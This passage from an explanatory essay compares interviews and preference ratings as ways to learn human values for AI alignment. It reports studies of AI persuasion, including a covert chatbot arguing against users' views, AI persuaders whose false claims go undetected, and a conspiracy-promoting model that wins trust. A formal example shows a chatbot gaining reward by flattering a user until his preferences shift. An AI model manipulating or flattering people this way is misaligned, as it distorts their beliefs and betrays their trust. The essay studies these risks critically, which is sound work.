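2. GPT-4 Turbo guessed which features the person was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it stole apples.
3. The person said whether the guess was right and could go back and revise their explanations.
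4. The system asked about episodes where it was least sure what the person would say.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 episodes, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted the labels on a held-out set of 20. It scored 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A version that used only the explanations from the first step scored 59%, and so did a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, which suggests that people meant different things by "respectful". Their explanations relied on 12 features, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

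Blair and colleagues attribute the nine-point gain to reflection, but the full system also had the extra answers from the fourth step. The comparison with the neural network is also slightly unfair to labels, because the network started with no information about respect, whereas the language model's pretraining data included text about it. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels took about eight minutes, half as long as the conversation.

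### From interviews to a whole public

A developer also needs a way to combine what different people say. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman define values as the criteria people use to choose, and propose a method called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult message and helps each person describe what they would pay attention to. For the café plan, one person might consider what gives the owner the courage to try, and another what the owner could still change before signing a lease.

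Other participants then read about someone who moves from one of these values to the other and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers become arrows between values, and the values that most arrows point to count as the wisest for that situation. Participants don't have to vote on what the chatbot should say, so people who disagree about the reply might still agree about which considerations matter.

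The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages, including one about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out on top. Those figures are high for such a divisive subject, but they measure satisfaction. They can't show that the statements the chatbot helped write were accurate, just as 13 convinced participants couldn't show that Yun's model was accurate.

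Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how well interviews predict people's survey answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey, as that person would. It matched the person's own answers about 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. With only demographic details such as age and race, it would have reached 71% on that measure.

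This is the best evidence that an interview captures something about a particular person. But the model predicted what people would say on a survey, including any answers they gave to look good or without much thought. A model can also predict someone's opinions without identifying which ones they would still hold after reflection.

Developers have since run interviews on a much larger scale. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) describes how a version of Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about using AI at work. Anthropic later asked roughly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted from AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents also take part in policy discussions. When the researchers included human participants, they added an instruction not to manipulate or deceive anyone, for example by inventing a celebrity's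 opinion.

### When the interviewer changes the answer

That instruction reflects a serious objection to all these methods. A person may form a preference while answering a question, and a skilled conversational partner can influence which one.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this influence can be. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters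 had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI models gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 claims and did about as well as debaters who had trained against the AI and moved people by 9.7 points. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

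These models were told to persuade, and an interviewer normally isn't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives some reason to think that everyday influence is much weaker. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

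Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, which may explain much of the difference.

For casual chat like the conversations with Day, the 1-point result is reassuring. But an interview about values, like the open conversation, keeps a person's attention on one subject throughout, and it can change what they think without being meant to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that was free to offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. The researchers detected no difference between this and deliberate persuasion. When they kept the model from using facts, the reduction was only 3.8 points.

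People may also resist an AI interviewer less than a human one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. The researchers told some of them that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had said that an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with one. For the same reason, people might not correct mistakes in an AI's summary of their values.

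This influence could have improved the results of Blair's experiment, because participants labelled the test episodes after a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo suggested features of respectful behaviour. If the model mentioned stealing apples and a participant then began to pay attention to stealing, the system would predict that participant's labels better, partly because it had helped to shape the standard the participant used. Asking some people to label the episodes before the conversation would show how much the influence mattered.

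A chatbot interviewer could limit its influence on people's answers by asking short questions and making few claims of its own. Developers could also be open about its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Disclosure helps only when the developer knows the chatbot is trying to persuade.

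### Preferences that the system can change

The problem becomes worse if a system is rewarded for satisfying preferences it helps to form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything the system does. The paper's model lets that function change over time, partly in response to the system's actions.

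Suppose the café owner has ten conversations with a chatbot. Write $a_t$ for the chatbot's reply in conversation $t$, and $\theta_t$ for what the owner wants at that point. If the chatbot tries to satisfy whatever the owner wants at the time, it maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} r_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

At the start, the owner gives frank advice a value of 1 and flattery a value of 0. But if the chatbot flatters him in the first conversation, he develops a taste for it. From the second conversation on, he gives flattery a value of 2 and frank advice 0. The better plan then depends on which version of the owner does the scoring:

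| Whose preferences count | Always frank | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's at the time of each conversation | 10 | 18 |
| The owner's at the start | 10 | 0 |
| The owner's at the end | 10 | 20 |

A chatbot that serves the owner's current wishes gives up one point in the first conversation to gain more in the other nine. Nobody has to program it to manipulate him. (The comparison also assumes that a point means the same to the owner before and after he changes, which is doubtful.)

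Scoring everything by the owner's original preferences removes this incentive, but it also ignores anything he learns later. Another owner might enjoy flattery at first, then have a bad year and come to appreciate frankness. A chatbot scored by her original preferences would go on flattering her.

Another option is to have the chatbot consider only the present conversation, so that it gains nothing from changing what the user wants later. It could still change the user's preferences by accident, or try to change them within a single long conversation. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

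An interviewer that only records answers has less incentive to influence them, because it isn't rewarded for any particular answer. But if developers train interviewers on how satisfied people feel with the result, an interviewer could earn more reward by steering people towards values that are easy to describe and pleasant to hear about.

### Reflection or manipulation?

If values are what people would stand by on reflection, a good interview should change some of their answers. Researchers need to distinguish those changes from ones the interviewer talked people into.

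In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by method. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. On this view, a chatbot persuades the café owner if it points out the weak customer estimate, and manipulates him if it invents a survey of local shoppers.

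People's impressions are a poor guide to which of these has happened. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to a model that argued for it and was free to lie. Both conversations changed people's beliefs, but people who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. An interviewer could therefore mislead people and still get high ratings.

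For claims of fact, the damage can be detected and undone. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect, and that telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theory.

Questions about values are harder, because an interviewer can influence people without saying anything false. It might ask the café rater, "Wouldn't you want to know if your own savings were at risk?" or "Would you want to be the person who crushed someone's dream?" Both questions invite her to reflect, but they push her toward opposite answers, and checking the facts can't show which one distorts her answer.

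*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls separating beneficial from harmful influence "a central challenge" and proposes a benchmark for it. A researcher who interviews people about their values could also test this directly by asking half the raters the question about savings first and the other half the question about dreams, then later asking each group the other question. If the groups ended up with similar views, the order wouldn't have mattered much and reflection would be a plausible explanation. If each group kept the views its first question had led it to, the interview would have measured the effect of the interviewer's choice of first question.

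Another check is to ask people again later, though the results are ambiguous. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop might mean that people never really accepted the arguments, but people also forget good reasons.

### Clicks and conversations compared

Conversations cost more than ratings. Yun and colleagues paid each participant about $84, enough for 168 ratings at Ghafouri and colleagues' assumed price of 50 cents each. But much of that money paid for the long interviews used to check the results, and a 16-minute conversation with an AI interviewer would cost far less.

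| | Choices between replies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What one person typically provides | 67 comparisons (Community Alignment) | 16 minutes (Blair) to two hours (Park) of answers |
| Largest example here | 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people | Interviews with about 81,000 people |
| What can make answers misleading | Labelling instructions, haste, the choice of replies | The wish to look good, leading questions, the model's guesses about what people didn't say |
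| What the record leaves out | The reason for the choice | Whether the person acts on what they say |

Clicks no longer have as clear an advantage in scale as they did in 2019, when Irving and Askell had no machine that could conduct an interview. They are still easier to train on, because a reward model can use them directly, while someone has to interpret a transcript first. If a language model interprets the transcript, its own leanings can affect the result, as seems to have happened with tradition and self-direction.

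It's less clear which method gets more honest answers. A rater who picks a flattering response has little chance to pose as someone who loves honesty, but she may just be following instructions. In an interview she can say what she believes, but also what she would like to believe. One of Yun's participants thought that people answer questionnaires in ways that make them feel better about themselves, and that he had unintentionally revealed some of his real motives in his chats. His view supports using casual conversation rather than direct questions, though this means drawing conclusions that the person never stated.

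Neither method is strongly linked to behaviour. In *PRISM-X*, the chatbot that people said they preferred was only slightly more likely than chance to be the one they used most. What people say in interviews can also differ from what they do. In Anthropic's study, 65% of professionals described AI as mainly helping them with their work and 35% as mainly doing it for them, but the company's records of how people use Claude showed an almost even split, 47% to 49%. The difference may be because the records covered different people, but people may also be more comfortable telling an interviewer that AI helps them. Park's simulated participants were also worse at predicting how people divided money in economic games than how they answered survey questions.

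Conversations are most useful for learning why someone chose a reply, which is what clicks show least well. A developer could interview a few hundred of its raters about choices they had just made and use their reasons to interpret the other raters' choices. If most of the interviewees who picked the flattering café reply said they had assumed the lease was signed, the developer could add that detail to the message and ask all the raters again.
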